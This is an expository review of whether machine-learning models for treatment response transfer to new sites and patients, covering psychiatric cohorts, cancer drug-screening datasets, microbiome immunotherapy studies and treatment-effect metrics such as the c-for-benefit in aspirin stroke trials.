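Suppose a brain region is expected to be 2.50 mm thick given a patient's age and sex, but the scan measures 2.71 mm. If this site's values are on average 0.05 mm too high (γ) and 1.2 times as spread out as they should be (δ), the corrected value is 2.50 + (2.71 − 2.50 − 0.05)/1.2 = 2.63 mm. Two of the six ENIGMA cohorts had only 13 and 16 patients. Samples this small give poor estimates of γ and δ, so ComBat stabilises the estimates by pooling information across all of a site's measurements.

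Harmonisation can also remove part of the signal, as Poirot and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose responders have an average thickness of 2.60 mm and non-responders 2.50 mm at every site, and all scanners measure perfectly. A site where 84% respond will then have a higher average than one where 38% respond. The correction removes this difference as if it were scanner error. If the two sites have equal numbers of patients, subtracting each site's average shrinks the gap between responders and non-responders in the pooled data from 0.100 mm to 0.078 mm.

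A hospital that was not in the training data has to scan a group of its own patients before anyone can estimate its γ and δ, so it can't use the model for its first patient.

In *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*, Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues (2022) tested whether such corrections are enough. Their main models used the strength of connections between brain regions to distinguish people with autism from people without it, so the evidence concerns diagnosis rather than treatment. Unlike the treatment studies, however, this study kept the number of training patients the same while varying how similar they were.

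The researchers first used each person's age, sex and scanning site to calculate a propensity score, the probability that someone with those characteristics has an autism diagnosis. They matched each person with autism to someone without it who had a similar score, ranked the pairs, and divided them into ten equal groups. Then they trained a model on five groups and tested it on each of the other five, repeating this for all 252 possible choices of training groups. They measured diversity as the average difference in propensity score between the training and test participants.

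In the first dataset, with 290 people from four sites, the AUC fell as diversity rose (r = −0.67). Models classified about 68% of people correctly when the test group was most like the training groups, and about 49% when it was least like them. Schnack and Kahn's shared-features model predicts this kind of loss. The article calls the main error in the least similar groups a false positive, but its figures are consistent only if these errors are false negatives.

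In the second dataset, with 126 people from three sites, the AUC rose with diversity (r = 0.41). Benkarim and colleagues suspect that sex explains the contradiction, because 36% of this sample was female, compared with under 2% of the first. When they analysed males and females separately, accuracy fell with diversity in both groups.

They also reproduced both patterns with artificial data. If the diagnosis is easiest to detect in people with very high or very low propensity scores, the test groups least like the training groups will also be the easiest to classify, and accuracy will rise with diversity. The measure therefore reflects both how unfamiliar people are to the model and how hard they are to diagnose.

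The exact correlations deserve little weight because all 252 models reuse the same ten groups, and because each group in the second dataset had only about 12 people.

Corrections made little difference. In the first dataset, the correlation between diversity and AUC went from −0.67 to −0.60 with ComBat and to −0.54 with ordinary regression. In the second, it went from 0.41 to 0.39 and 0.33, respectively. Benkarim and colleagues note that they had already matched participants on the same characteristics, which left less to correct. A more basic reason to expect limited benefit is that harmonisation aligns the averages and spreads of the predictors, not their relationships with the outcome. If a brain region is related to the outcome in one population but not in another, the model will still be wrong even if the region's values match perfectly.

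### From research volunteers to everyday patients

Research samples are more uniform than the patients a hospital normally treats, because studies have entry criteria and people have to volunteer. *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* reports a large test of whether a model can work despite this difference. The test covered 3,021 people diagnosed with depression in ten European samples, which included hospital patients, outpatients and members of the general population.

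The researchers first compared 366 inpatients from brain-scan studies in Münster with 352 everyday inpatients at the same hospital. The two groups differed in nearly every area measured. The everyday patients had a more severe course of illness, took more sedatives and stimulants, and recalled more physical neglect in childhood. Clinicians rated their current symptoms as worse, although the two groups rated their own symptoms similarly.

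An elastic net trained on the research patients with 76 variables predicted the severity of depression with a cross-validated correlation of 0.57. A simpler model, trained on the same patients, used only the five most important variables: general functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, emotional abuse in childhood, and physical complaints such as pain. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with severity across the nine other samples.

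| Sample | Correlation with current severity |
|---|---|
| Everyday inpatients, same hospital | 0.73 |
| Everyday outpatients, Münster | 0.50 |
| General population | 0.48 |

The lowest result came from the sample least like the training patients. Many people in that sample were not depressed at the time, and it had data on only two of the five predictors. The result among everyday inpatients may be high partly because they varied more. Their extraversion scores had a standard deviation of 18.8 points, compared with 14.5 among the research patients, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation.

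This is good evidence that a model trained on selected patients can work in unselected ones, but the model predicted how depressed people were when they answered the questions, which is much easier than predicting treatment response. Someone who is currently depressed is likely to function poorly and report more neuroticism and physical complaints, so several of the predictors partly measure the outcome. However, the researchers report that the model still generalised without neuroticism and functioning as predictors. Chekroud and colleagues' models, by contrast, predicted a future outcome.

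The researchers also used the model, without retraining it, to predict severity after treatment in five of the samples. The correlation between predicted and actual severity was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.20 to 0.54 in individual samples. It was lowest among outpatients whose therapy lasted 614 days on average, and errors tended to be larger after longer treatments. A correlation of 0.50 doesn't show that the model predicts response, because final severity depends so much on initial severity, as it did in the schizophrenia studies.

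The paper converts these correlations into accuracies that are too high, equating 0.73 with 87% and 0.50 with 75%. If predicted and actual severity both follow normal curves and are split at their medians, 76% and 67% of patients would fall on the correct side of the median.

A further analysis came closer to testing prediction of treatment response. Of the 790 people with two measurements, the researchers tried to identify the 91 who were severely depressed both before and after treatment. Leaving out one site at a time, they reached an average balanced accuracy of 66%, ranging from 50% to 86%. But the comparison group included everyone who was not severely depressed at the start. A model could therefore score well by detecting severe initial depression, even if it could not tell which severely depressed patients would recover.

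The "everyday" samples were not fully representative either. Most came from studies that patients had agreed to join, and the researchers note that these studies did not include people on closed wards or people who were suicidal.

### A model for one service

A model that a single service builds for its own use only has to keep working for that service's future patients. *Prediction of Clinically Meaningful Improvement After Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Kravchenko, Halvorsen and colleagues, August 2026) tested this approach with 1,790 patients at the Stockholm internet clinic: 858 with depression, 469 with panic disorder and 463 with social anxiety.

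The predictors were 56 facts known before treatment, from patients' questionnaires and from national registers of diagnoses, prescriptions, income and employment. Patients counted as improved if their symptoms fell by at least 40% (30% for social anxiety) or if their final score was below a cutoff for remission.

The researchers trained the models on the earliest 80% of patients and tested them on the latest 20%, a design known as temporal validation, rather than splitting the patients at random. The best model had an AUC of 0.749 (95% confidence interval 0.698 to 0.797) in the 356 later patients. In nested cross-validation on the earlier patients, the models had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.70, so accuracy did not fall over time. The researchers also tried genetic scores, which predicted little better than chance (AUC 0.512).

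By the time the later patients were treated, the clinic had begun to accept more severe cases, and the share who improved had fallen from 63.7% to 56.7%. The models' predicted probabilities of improvement were therefore too high on average, as expected when the base rate falls. To correct this, Kravchenko and colleagues recommend that a service using its own model recalibrate it on recent patients, which is fairly easy because the service already records their outcomes.

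Some of the accuracy comes from having three disorders in the sample. Improvement rates were 81% for panic disorder, 58% for depression and 52% for social anxiety, and a model given only the diagnosis had an AUC of 0.625. When the researchers removed panic disorder from both training and testing, the full model's AUC fell to 0.693. They attribute part of this drop to the smaller sample, but there were also fewer pairs that the diagnosis made easy to rank, such as a patient with panic disorder who improved and one with social anxiety who did not. The clinic already knows each patient's diagnosis, so it needs a model that can distinguish between patients who share one.

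The definition of improvement mattered even more. With the same algorithm and the same patients, the AUC was 0.828 for remission and 0.685 for the required reduction in symptoms. As in schizophrenia, the AUC for remission partly reflects how ill patients were at the start.

This model would be hard to use elsewhere because it relies on registers that Swedish researchers can link through each resident's personal identity number. A version with 28 self-reported items would be easier to use in other places, but its AUC was 0.695. The clinic's patients also had mild to moderate illness, were well educated on average, and had mostly referred themselves. Kravchenko and colleagues are planning a trial with new patients at the same clinic, and say that tests in other countries and services will have to follow.

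### Size, similarity and reach

The Stockholm data show how much a service loses by building a separate model for each disorder. The table applies the usual minimum of ten patients with the rarer outcome for each predictor, which comes to 560 such patients for the 56 candidate predictors. In every group, the rarer outcome was failure to improve.

| Training patients | Share of the sample | Did not improve | Per candidate predictor |
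|---|---|---|---|
| All three disorders | 100% | 675 | 12.1 |
| Depression | 48% | 363 | 6.5 |
| Social anxiety | 26% | 223 | 4.0 |
| Panic disorder | 26% | 89 | 1.6 |

Only the pooled sample meets the minimum sample size. A panic disorder model would need far fewer predictors or several times as many patients, and it would be of no use to three quarters of the clinic's patients. In an exploratory comparison, Kravchenko and colleagues also found that models trained on all three disorders did better than models trained on only one.

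Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of similarity, because the narrower sample nearly always differed in something else as well.

| Comparison | What else differed | Likely effect on the narrower sample's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OCD only or many diagnoses (Hilbert and colleagues) | Clinic, predictors and number of patients | Unclear, since these could pull in different directions |
| Subgroups or all patients at one centre (Hilbert and colleagues) | Number of patients | Lower |
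| One disorder or three (Zantvoort and colleagues) | Number of patients, in most comparisons | Lower |
| One cohort or six (Poirot and colleagues) | Number of patients | Lower |
| Extreme quarters or all patients (Poirot and colleagues) | Selection by outcome | Higher |
| Without or with panic disorder (Kravchenko and colleagues) | Number of patients, and differences in improvement between disorders | Lower |

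Most of these differences put the narrower sample at a disadvantage, so the lack of a clear benefit doesn't prove that similarity is useless. It might help if both samples had the same number of patients. Benkarim and colleagues did use equal numbers, and results from their first dataset suggest that models do better on people who resemble the training sample, but they studied diagnosis rather than treatment response.

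A clinic with a fixed set of records, however, loses patients when it narrows the sample. Its choice is between 1,790 patients with various diagnoses and 469 with panic disorder. The right comparison for its decision therefore includes the loss of size, and on that basis the studies provide little reason to narrow the sample by diagnosis.

A narrow sample is easier to justify when a clinic can recruit enough patients of one kind, or when a disorder has its own informative predictors, as OCD may. Otherwise the clinic can train on everyone, include diagnosis as a predictor, and report accuracy separately for each disorder. A model with an overall AUC of 0.75 could rank patients with depression fairly well but patients with panic disorder no better than chance.

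## Cancer drug response: laboratory datasets and patient cohorts

In most of the psychiatric comparisons, the patients, the treatment and the outcome measure all changed together. Cancer research allows a cleaner test because several laboratories have tried the same drugs on the same cell lines, which are tumour cells that keep dividing outside the body. If a model poorly predicts another laboratory's results for a cell line and drug that were both in its training data, the cause can't be a new kind of patient. Psychiatrists can't run this test because a patient can't have the same first course of a drug in two hospitals.

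Cancer models also have predictors that are closer to the drug's action. They can use the activity of thousands of genes in the cells the drug is meant to kill, while models for antipsychotics have to rely on symptom scores and life histories.

To screen a drug, a laboratory exposes each cell line to several doses, measures how many cells survive, and often summarises the resulting curve in one number. Because this outcome is continuous, most of these studies report R²:

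R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the test data's average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the test average has an R² of 0. A model that does worse than that has a negative R², which poor calibration alone can cause. If a model ranks every result correctly but all its predictions are 1.2 standard deviations too high, R² is 1 − 1.2² = −0.44.

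### The same drugs in different laboratories

Researchers found early on that predictors of drug response can fail on a new dataset. *Revisiting inconsistency in large pharmacogenomic studies* cites nine predictors that did well in cross-validation on one dataset. Only four of them also did well on a second dataset, even though the cell lines and drugs were the same.

Xia, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *A cross-study analysis of drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, trained three algorithms on each of five collections and tested them on the other four. For comparison, they also cross-validated within each collection, holding out whole cell lines. The table shows R² for their best algorithm, a neural network, in the three largest collections: NCI60 (from the US National Cancer Institute), CTRP (the Cancer Therapeutics Response Portal) and GDSC (Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer).

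| Trained on | Tested on NCI60 | Tested on CTRP | Tested on GDSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI60 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| CTRP | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| GDSC | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

R² fell by more than half for most pairings of training and test collections, even though the collections share many cell lines and drugs. Improvement within a collection was also a poor guide to improvement across collections. For models trained on CTRP, replacing a random forest with a stronger tree-based method raised R² from 0.30 to 0.67 within CTRP, but only from 0.45 to 0.56 in a fourth collection, the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia (CCLE).

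Part of the loss comes from the measurements, and no model could avoid it. Some laboratories tested the same cell line and drug more than once. In GDSC, the average of the repeats explained 81% of the variation among the individual measurements, and in CTRP 86%. These figures are too generous as an upper limit, because each measurement is part of the average that predicts it. With two repeats, this hides half of the random error. A model that knew the true values would therefore reach an R² of only about 0.6 in GDSC and 0.7 in CTRP, and the neural network's 0.53 and 0.68 are already close to that. (The estimate is rough, since repeats made up less than 5% of the data in both collections.)

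Drug response measurements differ more between laboratories than within the same laboratory. Xia and colleagues used CTRP's measurements as predictions for the same cell lines and drugs in other datasets. R² was about 0.65 in CCLE, which uses the same chemical test for living cells, and 0.31 in GDSC, which used a different one. The gap persisted when they kept only seven drugs tested in all three datasets. However, NCI60 also used a different test and agreed with CTRP almost as well as CCLE did, so a change of test doesn't always reduce agreement this much. A model could exceed these R² values because it can average out errors across many training measurements, which a single measurement can't do.

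CTRP was the best training set for all three algorithms, although GDSC has more cell lines and NCI60 has far more drugs. Xia and colleagues attribute this to CTRP's choice of drugs, which act on more than 250 proteins. When they removed most of CTRP's cell lines but kept all the drugs, the models still predicted responses in other datasets nearly as well. Removing drugs reduced accuracy much more.

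Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues repeated the exercise with seven models in *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models* (2026) and found the same pattern. Their strongest model had an average R² of 0.785 when trained and tested on the same collection. When trained on CTRP, it reached 0.63 in CCLE and 0.44 in gCSI, a collection from Genentech. Training on gCSI and testing on CTRP gave an R² of −1.41. gCSI has only 16 drugs and covers about 2% of those in CTRP. Across all pairs of collections, models transferred better when a larger share of the test drugs was in the training data (rank correlation 0.95).

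The model that performed best within one dataset did not always transfer best to another. GraphDRP outscored DeepCDR in CTRP, 0.85 to 0.81, but scored lower in gCSI, 0.22 to 0.40.

### Predicting the drug or predicting the tumour

Drug overlap matters so much because most of the variation in these datasets is between drugs. A potent drug kills nearly every cell line at a low dose, and a weak one does little to any of them. In *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*, Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026) found that a rule that predicts each drug's average effect and ignores the tumour has an R² of 0.675 in CTRP. Adding each cell line's average sensitivity raises the R² to 0.736.

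A doctor choosing a drug needs to know whether the patient's tumour is unusually sensitive to it. To measure how well models predict this, Bernett and colleagues subtracted the drug and cell-line averages from both predictions and results. In cell lines absent from the training data, the best model explained 19% of the remaining variation. In tumours from an organ absent from the training data, no model explained more than 8%. For new drugs, R² was about zero even without subtracting the averages.

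The psychiatric studies had the same problem with final symptom scores, which a model can predict from initial severity without being able to predict improvement. The usual accuracy figures don't show this problem in either field. The predictions of one complex neural network had a correlation of 0.91 with the results across all drugs, but only 0.56 within a single drug.

More training data helps only if it adds the right kind of variety. In *Large-scale AI-Ready Data for Anti-Cancer Drug Response Modeling*, Lavelle, Zhu and colleagues (2026) enlarged a standard training set to millions of measurements. One model's R² for new drugs rose from 0.03 to 0.22, but its R² for new cell lines went from 0.60 to 0.58. Nearly four fifths of the enlarged dataset came from NCI60, which had tested more than 53,000 compounds on 85 cell lines, so the models had many more drugs to learn from but hardly any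 more cell lines. Lavelle and colleagues suspect that NCI60's different test for living cells also limited the models' performance.

### From cell lines to patients' tumours

Cell lines change over years in culture. Organoids, small three-dimensional cultures grown from a patient's tumour, keep more of the tumour's original features. In *PDO Drug Screening Data for Evaluating and Training AI Drug Response Prediction Models* (November 2026), Zhu, Marlor and colleagues tested six models on four new organoid screens, mostly of colorectal cancer. They first trained the models on five cell-line collections, where the average R² for new cell lines was 0.68. Three of the screens also included two cell lines as a check.

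| Screen | Organoids | R² in the screen's ordinary cell lines | R² in its organoids | R² in new organoids after adding others from the same screen to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.23 | −0.25 | −1.37 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.16 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 47 | None tested | 0.11 | 0.57 |

Much of the drop must come from how each laboratory ran its tests rather than from biological differences between organoids and cell lines, because the models also failed on ordinary cell lines in the second and third screens. This is consistent with the laboratories' own results, which correlated at only 0.37 to 0.65 where two of the first three screens had tested the same drug on the same cells.

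Adding organoids from the same screen to the training data helped in three of the four screens. In the second screen, most models' results varied greatly between tests. Some of the gain probably comes from the models learning how strong each drug looks in that laboratory, because R² still includes the drug averages. That would help a clinic that tested its patients' tumours in its own laboratory, but it is not evidence that the models got better at telling one patient's tumour from another's.

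Pretraining is another proposed remedy. Researchers first train a model on a large body of related data, then adapt it with a smaller number of examples from the target setting. So far it has brought little improvement between laboratory datasets:

- *Sample-Efficient Adaptation of Drug-Response Models to Patient Tumors under Strong Biological Domain Shift* (2026) compared a model pretrained on data without drug responses with an ordinary one. When tested on CCLE, which neither had trained on, they performed about equally well. The paper argues that the benefit appears only when the shift is larger, as it is between cell lines and patients.
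- Bernett and colleagues included a network that describes each drug using ChemBERTa, a language model pretrained on chemical formulas. In new collections, simple combinations of decision trees had smaller errors than any of the neural networks.
- Zhu and colleagues took models trained on cell lines and continued their training on organoids. In new organoids, this was at best moderately better than training on both kinds of data at once. It also had a cost. After GraphDRP was adapted to the first screen, its R² in cell lines fell from 0.68 to 0.04.

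Bernett and colleagues also tested their models on leukaemia cells taken from patients and on breast tumours grown in mice. Their accuracy was even lower than on other cell-line collections. On the leukaemia cells, no model did better than the drug and cell-line averages.

### What cell survival leaves out

Even a perfect prediction of cell survival would not tell a doctor which drug to give. Bernett and colleagues point out that the doses that kill cells in a dish can't be compared directly between drugs, because patients take different drugs at very different doses. These screens also contain no healthy tissue, so they can't show whether a dose that destroys the tumour would be too toxic for the patient.

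A culture also lacks the blood vessels that carry a drug to the tumour, the liver that breaks it down and the immune system. Immune checkpoint inhibitors, for example, can't be tested in a dish of tumour cells because they work by releasing a brake on immune cells. Researchers measure cell death in a culture over a few days, while patients care about how long and how well they live. To learn whether a model identifies the people who benefit from a treatment, researchers need a randomised comparison in patients, as they have for a model of hormone therapy in prostate cancer.

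### Immunotherapy in four groups of patients

Patient cohorts avoid these gaps, but they are much smaller. In their colorectal cancer review, *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification, treatment response*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found some externally tested models that predict whether treatment before surgery will leave no living tumour, but they judged models for immunotherapy response to be at an early stage.

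In *Gene-level gut microbiome signatures as predictive biomarkers for response to immune checkpoint inhibitors*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for predictors in gut bacteria, which may influence how the immune system responds to these drugs. They had 347 stool samples from four published cohorts. Patients in one cohort had various rare cancers, and all received a combination of two checkpoint inhibitors. Patients in the other three had melanoma. Everyone in two of these cohorts received a single drug, while 62% of patients in the third received the combination.

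For each sample, the researchers measured the abundance of 161,107 fragments of bacterial DNA. Their neural network combined these measurements with information about the bacteria's proteins from a pretrained protein model. In cross-validation within single cohorts, the AUC reached 0.89 for the rare cancers and 0.97 in one melanoma cohort.

The model was then trained on one cohort at a time and tested on the others. When it was trained on one melanoma cohort and tested on another, the AUC was never above 0.59. The model trained on the rare-cancer cohort did much better in the mixed melanoma cohort, but mainly in patients who had received the same combination as the rare-cancer patients.

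| Trained on | AUC in melanoma patients on the combination | AUC in melanoma patients on one drug |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cancers, combination | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Melanoma, one drug (two cohorts) | 0.37 and 0.38 | Up to 0.64 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences in drug regimen limit how well such models transfer. This is plausible because a model can only learn who responds to the treatment its training patients received, but there were too few patients to establish it. The mixed cohort had 39 patients, about 24 on the combination and 15 on one drug. The rare-cancer model's two AUCs differ by 0.20, but their standard errors are roughly 0.07 and 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

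The article also gives the same figure, 0.8786, for the combination patients and for the whole mixed cohort, but it fits only the combination patients. If 14 of those 24 patients responded, there are 140 pairs of a responder and a non-responder, and ranking 123 of them correctly gives 0.8786. The whole cohort has 19 responders and 20 non-responders, which makes 380 pairs, and no number of correctly ranked pairs out of 380 gives that figure.

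Even between two of the melanoma cohorts treated with the same type of drug, models trained on one did little better than chance in the other. Zhang and colleagues mention differences in how the original studies collected stool and extracted DNA, which could have the same effect as a change of laboratory test in the cell-line studies. They also defined the DNA fragments using only the rare-cancer cohort, which may have favoured models trained on it.

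The high accuracy within cohorts may be partly an artefact. The researchers kept the 80,000 fragments most informative about the outcome, but don't state in the article's methods whether they chose these separately in each training fold. In one melanoma cohort, this selection raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.97. Information leakage would produce this kind of jump within a cohort and a sharp drop in accuracy in other cohorts.

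### Whether trial results hold for sicker patients

In *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients using machine learning-based trial emulations*, Orcutt, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether the average benefit found in a trial also holds for ordinary patients. Their study, TrialTranslator, often comes up in discussions of generalizability in cancer, but its question differs from how reliably machine learning predicts treatment response in new groups. They used American health records to imitate 11 major trials in four common advanced cancers, comparing patients who had received the treatments each trial compared.

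This study used machine learning only to sort patients by how long they were likely to live. In the low-risk and medium-risk groups, survival and the benefit of treatment were similar to those in the original trials. High-risk patients died sooner and benefited less from the treatment.

The study suggests that a treatment's effect can change with the mix of patients, but it didn't test whether a response model transfers, because no model predicted who would respond. A model trained on trial volunteers would have learned little about the high-risk patients and could overestimate how much they would benefit. But doctors chose the treatments in these records, so unrecorded differences between the treatment groups could partly explain why the benefit was smaller.

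## Predicting who benefits: tests in randomised trials

A patient with a high predicted chance of response may gain nothing from treatment. Most models don't address this. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, note that most machine-learning models in depression predict the outcome of a single treatment, although doctors have to choose between several. Consider two hypothetical people with depression:

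| | Still depressed after 12 weeks, with treatment | Still depressed after 12 weeks, without treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Patient B | 60% | 85% | −25 points |

Patient A has mild symptoms that began recently and will probably recover anyway. Patient B has been ill for years. A response model would correctly rank A far above B, because A is twice as likely to recover on treatment. But treating 100 people like B produces 25 extra recoveries, while treating 100 people like A produces none. A clinic with one free place that relied on the response model would offer the place to A instead of B.

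### The conditional treatment effect

To compare A and B properly, a model has to predict a difference. Let Y = 1 mean that a bad outcome occurs, and let x stand for everything recorded about a patient before treatment. The conditional treatment effect is

τ(x) = P(Y = 1 | treated, x) − P(Y = 1 | untreated, x)

τ is 0 for patient A and −0.25 for patient B, where a negative value means benefit. Researchers can estimate both probabilities from a randomised trial because chance decides who gets the treatment. Treated and untreated patients with the same x differ, on average, only in their treatment. In ordinary clinical records, they may also differ in whatever led doctors to treat some patients and not others.

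Many papers call τ(x) the "individualised treatment effect", but it is an average over people who share the recorded characteristics, as *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2022) explains. Recording one more characteristic can change it. The effect on a single patient can't be observed, because a patient is either treated or not treated at a given time, so only one of the two outcomes happens. If B is treated and recovers, nobody can tell whether B would have recovered without treatment. Trying the other option later doesn't settle the question, because by then the illness has changed.

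The simplest way to estimate the effect is to fit one model to the treated patients and another to the untreated ones, predict each new patient's outcome with both, and subtract one prediction from the other. This is called a T-learner (T for "two"). Another way is to fit a single model that includes the treatment and its interactions with other predictors, as Chekroud and colleagues did for antipsychotics. A third method, the causal forest, builds decision trees that split patients where the effect of treatment differs most, rather than where the outcome differs most.

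Predicting who benefits from a treatment takes far more patients than predicting outcomes. In a trial of N patients, half of them treated, the average effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If researchers split the patients into two equal groups, such as older and younger, the difference between the two groups' effects has a standard error of 4σ/√N. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many patients as detecting the average effect. Detecting a difference half as large takes sixteen times as many.

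### Scoring a model on effects that nobody can see

Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2018), in *The proposed ‘concordance-statistic for benefit’ provided a useful metric*, adapted the AUC to this problem. Their measure, the c-for-benefit, uses pairs of similar patients as a substitute for the missing outcomes:

1. Use the model to predict the treatment effect for every patient in a randomised trial.
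2. Match each treated patient with an untreated one who has a similar predicted effect.
3. Subtract the untreated patient's outcome from the treated patient's. The result, the pair's "observed effect", is −1 if only the untreated patient had the bad outcome, +1 if only the treated patient did, and 0 if their outcomes were the same.
4. Average the two patients' predicted effects to get the pair's predicted effect.
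5. Compare every pair with every other pair that has a different observed effect. The c-for-benefit is the share of these comparisons in which the pair with the greater observed benefit also had the greater predicted benefit.

Here are three matched pairs:

| Pair | Predicted effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.08 | −1 (benefit) |
| 2 | −0.03 | +1 (harm) |
| 3 | +0.01 | 0 (no difference) |

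The model predicted more benefit for pair 1 than for pairs 2 and 3, and the observed effects agree in both comparisons. It also predicted more benefit for pair 2 than for pair 3, but the observed benefit was smaller in pair 2. Two of the three comparisons agree, so the c-for-benefit is 0.67, compared with the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The c-for-benefit can reveal differences between models with similar AUCs. Van Klaveren and colleagues compared two models on data from a trial of stents against bypass surgery. The models predicted outcomes about equally well, with c-statistics (a version of the AUC) of 0.725 and 0.719, but their c-for-benefit values were 0.590 and 0.552.

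Even a perfect model usually scores far below 1, so low values like these don't necessarily mean that a model is poor. Suppose everyone in a trial has a 50% risk of the bad outcome without treatment, and treatment lowers the risk to 45% for half of them and raises it to 52% for the other half. A model that predicts these effects exactly has a c-for-benefit of only 0.52, because chance determines most of the observed effects. Even among the patients who benefit, 27.5% of pairs show benefit and 22.5% show harm. A score of 0.52 can therefore come from a poor model, or from an excellent one in a population where the effect varies little.

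Matching causes another problem, because two patients with the same predicted effect may have very different risks without treatment, and the pair's observed effect then partly reflects that difference. Hoogland and colleagues showed in simulations that this pulls the score slightly towards 0.5. A later version of the score, which also changes how each pair's predicted effect is calculated, made models look better than they were. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* adds that the score's "true" value depends on how researchers match patients.

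Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Methodological concerns about “concordance-statistic for benefit” as a measure of discrimination*, found cases in which the best possible model scores below 0.5. In one, surgery helps 74% of patients with low-grade tumours and harms 25%, while it helps 68% of those with high-grade tumours and harms 14%. The average benefit is larger for high-grade tumours (0.54 against 0.49), so a correct model ranks those patients first. But patients with low-grade tumours are more likely to be helped, and the correct model scores 0.49. Such cases need an unusual mix of benefit and harm, so the measure is still worth using alongside others.

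Researchers can avoid matching by sorting patients into groups by predicted effect and comparing the outcomes of treated and untreated patients within each group. If the model is accurate, the observed effect in each group should be close to the predicted one.

### Seventeen methods and two aspirin trials

In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of measure to 17 methods. They used data from two of the largest trials in stroke medicine, the International Stroke Trial (19,435 patients) and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial (21,106 patients). Both trials randomly assigned patients to start aspirin soon after a stroke or go without it. On average, aspirin prevented about 13 cases of death or dependency per 1,000 patients.

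The researchers trained each method on a random two thirds of the patients in the international trial and tested it on the remaining third. The models predicted death or dependency at six months from age, blood pressure, level of consciousness, neurological deficits and other facts recorded on admission.

The table gives results for seven of the methods. The pseudo-R² comes from grouping patients by predicted effect. It is 1 if the predicted effects match the observed ones in every group, 0 if they are only as close to the observed effects as the trial's average effect is, and negative if they are further away.

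| Method | c-for-benefit, training | c-for-benefit, test | Pseudo-R², training | Pseudo-R², test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner, random forest | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.245 | −5.855 |
| T-learner, boosted trees | 0.657 | 0.491 | 0.590 | −3.348 |
| T-learner, logistic regression | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.685 | −1.701 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| GANITE (a neural network) | 0.519 | 0.512 | −0.647 | −1.870 |
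| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.062 | −0.014 |
| X-learner, Bayesian trees | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.430 | 0.426 |

The random forest was almost perfect on the patients it was trained on but slightly worse than guessing on new ones. Overfitting can produce this result almost automatically. Suppose one patient took aspirin and died, and another went without aspirin and survived. The forest for treated patients was trained on the death, so it predicts a high risk with aspirin for the first patient. The forest for untreated patients was trained on the survival, so it predicts a low risk without aspirin for the second. Aspirin therefore looks harmful for both. The matching step pairs them because their predicted effects are similar, and the pair's observed effect of +1 appears to confirm the prediction. This agreement does not carry over to patients whose outcomes the forests were not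 trained on.

Logistic regression overfitted much less, but its predictions were no more useful. Its pseudo-R² of −1.701 means its predicted effects were 2.7 times as far from the observed effects as the trial's average effect was.

The last two methods in the table did better, scoring 0.522 and 0.524. With about 3,000 matched pairs in the test data, the standard error of the c-for-benefit is roughly 0.009, so both scores are more than two standard errors above chance. The X-learner, which uses each group's model to fill in the other group's missing outcomes, also kept its pseudo-R². But these are the best two of 17 methods on one random split, and with that many methods some are likely to score high by luck. Chen and colleagues report that every method showed discrepancies between training and test data when the two trials were merged or when one was used for training and the other for testing.

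A third measure, a model-based version of the c-for-benefit, barely fell for logistic regression, from 0.553 in training to 0.551 in testing. This version replaces observed outcomes with predicted ones. Hoogland and colleagues, who proposed it, warn that those predictions have to come from a separate model fitted to the new data. If they come from the model being tested, the score only shows how well that model would rank patients if it were correct. Chen and colleagues don't mention fitting a separate model. If they didn't fit one, that may be why the score hardly changed.

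The same methods, even the simple ones, predicted well which patients were likely to die or become dependent, but they could not predict which patients aspirin would help.

To test the models between trials, the researchers had to use an outcome that both trials shared. They used death, measured within 14 days in the international trial and within four weeks in the Chinese one. The trials also differed in aspirin dose, length of treatment, patients' ages and types of stroke. Models from each trial failed to predict benefit in the other. This is little evidence about transportability, because the models had also failed to predict benefit in the trial they came from.

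### Whether there was anything to find

Aspirin may help nearly all stroke patients by about the same small amount. If so, no method could have predicted who would benefit more, and the study would be weak evidence about prediction for treatments whose effects vary more.

Chen and colleagues reply that effects probably do vary. They cite research suggesting that aspirin can increase bleeding in the brain, and that it inhibits clotting less in postmenopausal women than in men who have had a stroke. They call this evidence suggestive, but it supports their claim only weakly, because a difference in how platelets react to aspirin doesn't show how much its effect on death or dependency differs between patients.

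The researchers' own simulations partly support the objection. In artificial trials where the treatment effect clearly varied between patients, T-learners based on logistic regression estimated it accurately if the model had the right form, but causal forests and random forests still did poorly. When the effect hardly depended on patients' characteristics, all methods failed, as they did in the real trials.

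A test also needs enough patients to detect differences in benefit. In the third of the international trial used for testing, the difference in aspirin's effect between two equal groups of patients has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with an average effect of 1.3 points. One half of the patients would have to gain about five points more than the other half for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. If aspirin helped some patients by three points and others not at all, this test would probably not detect the difference.

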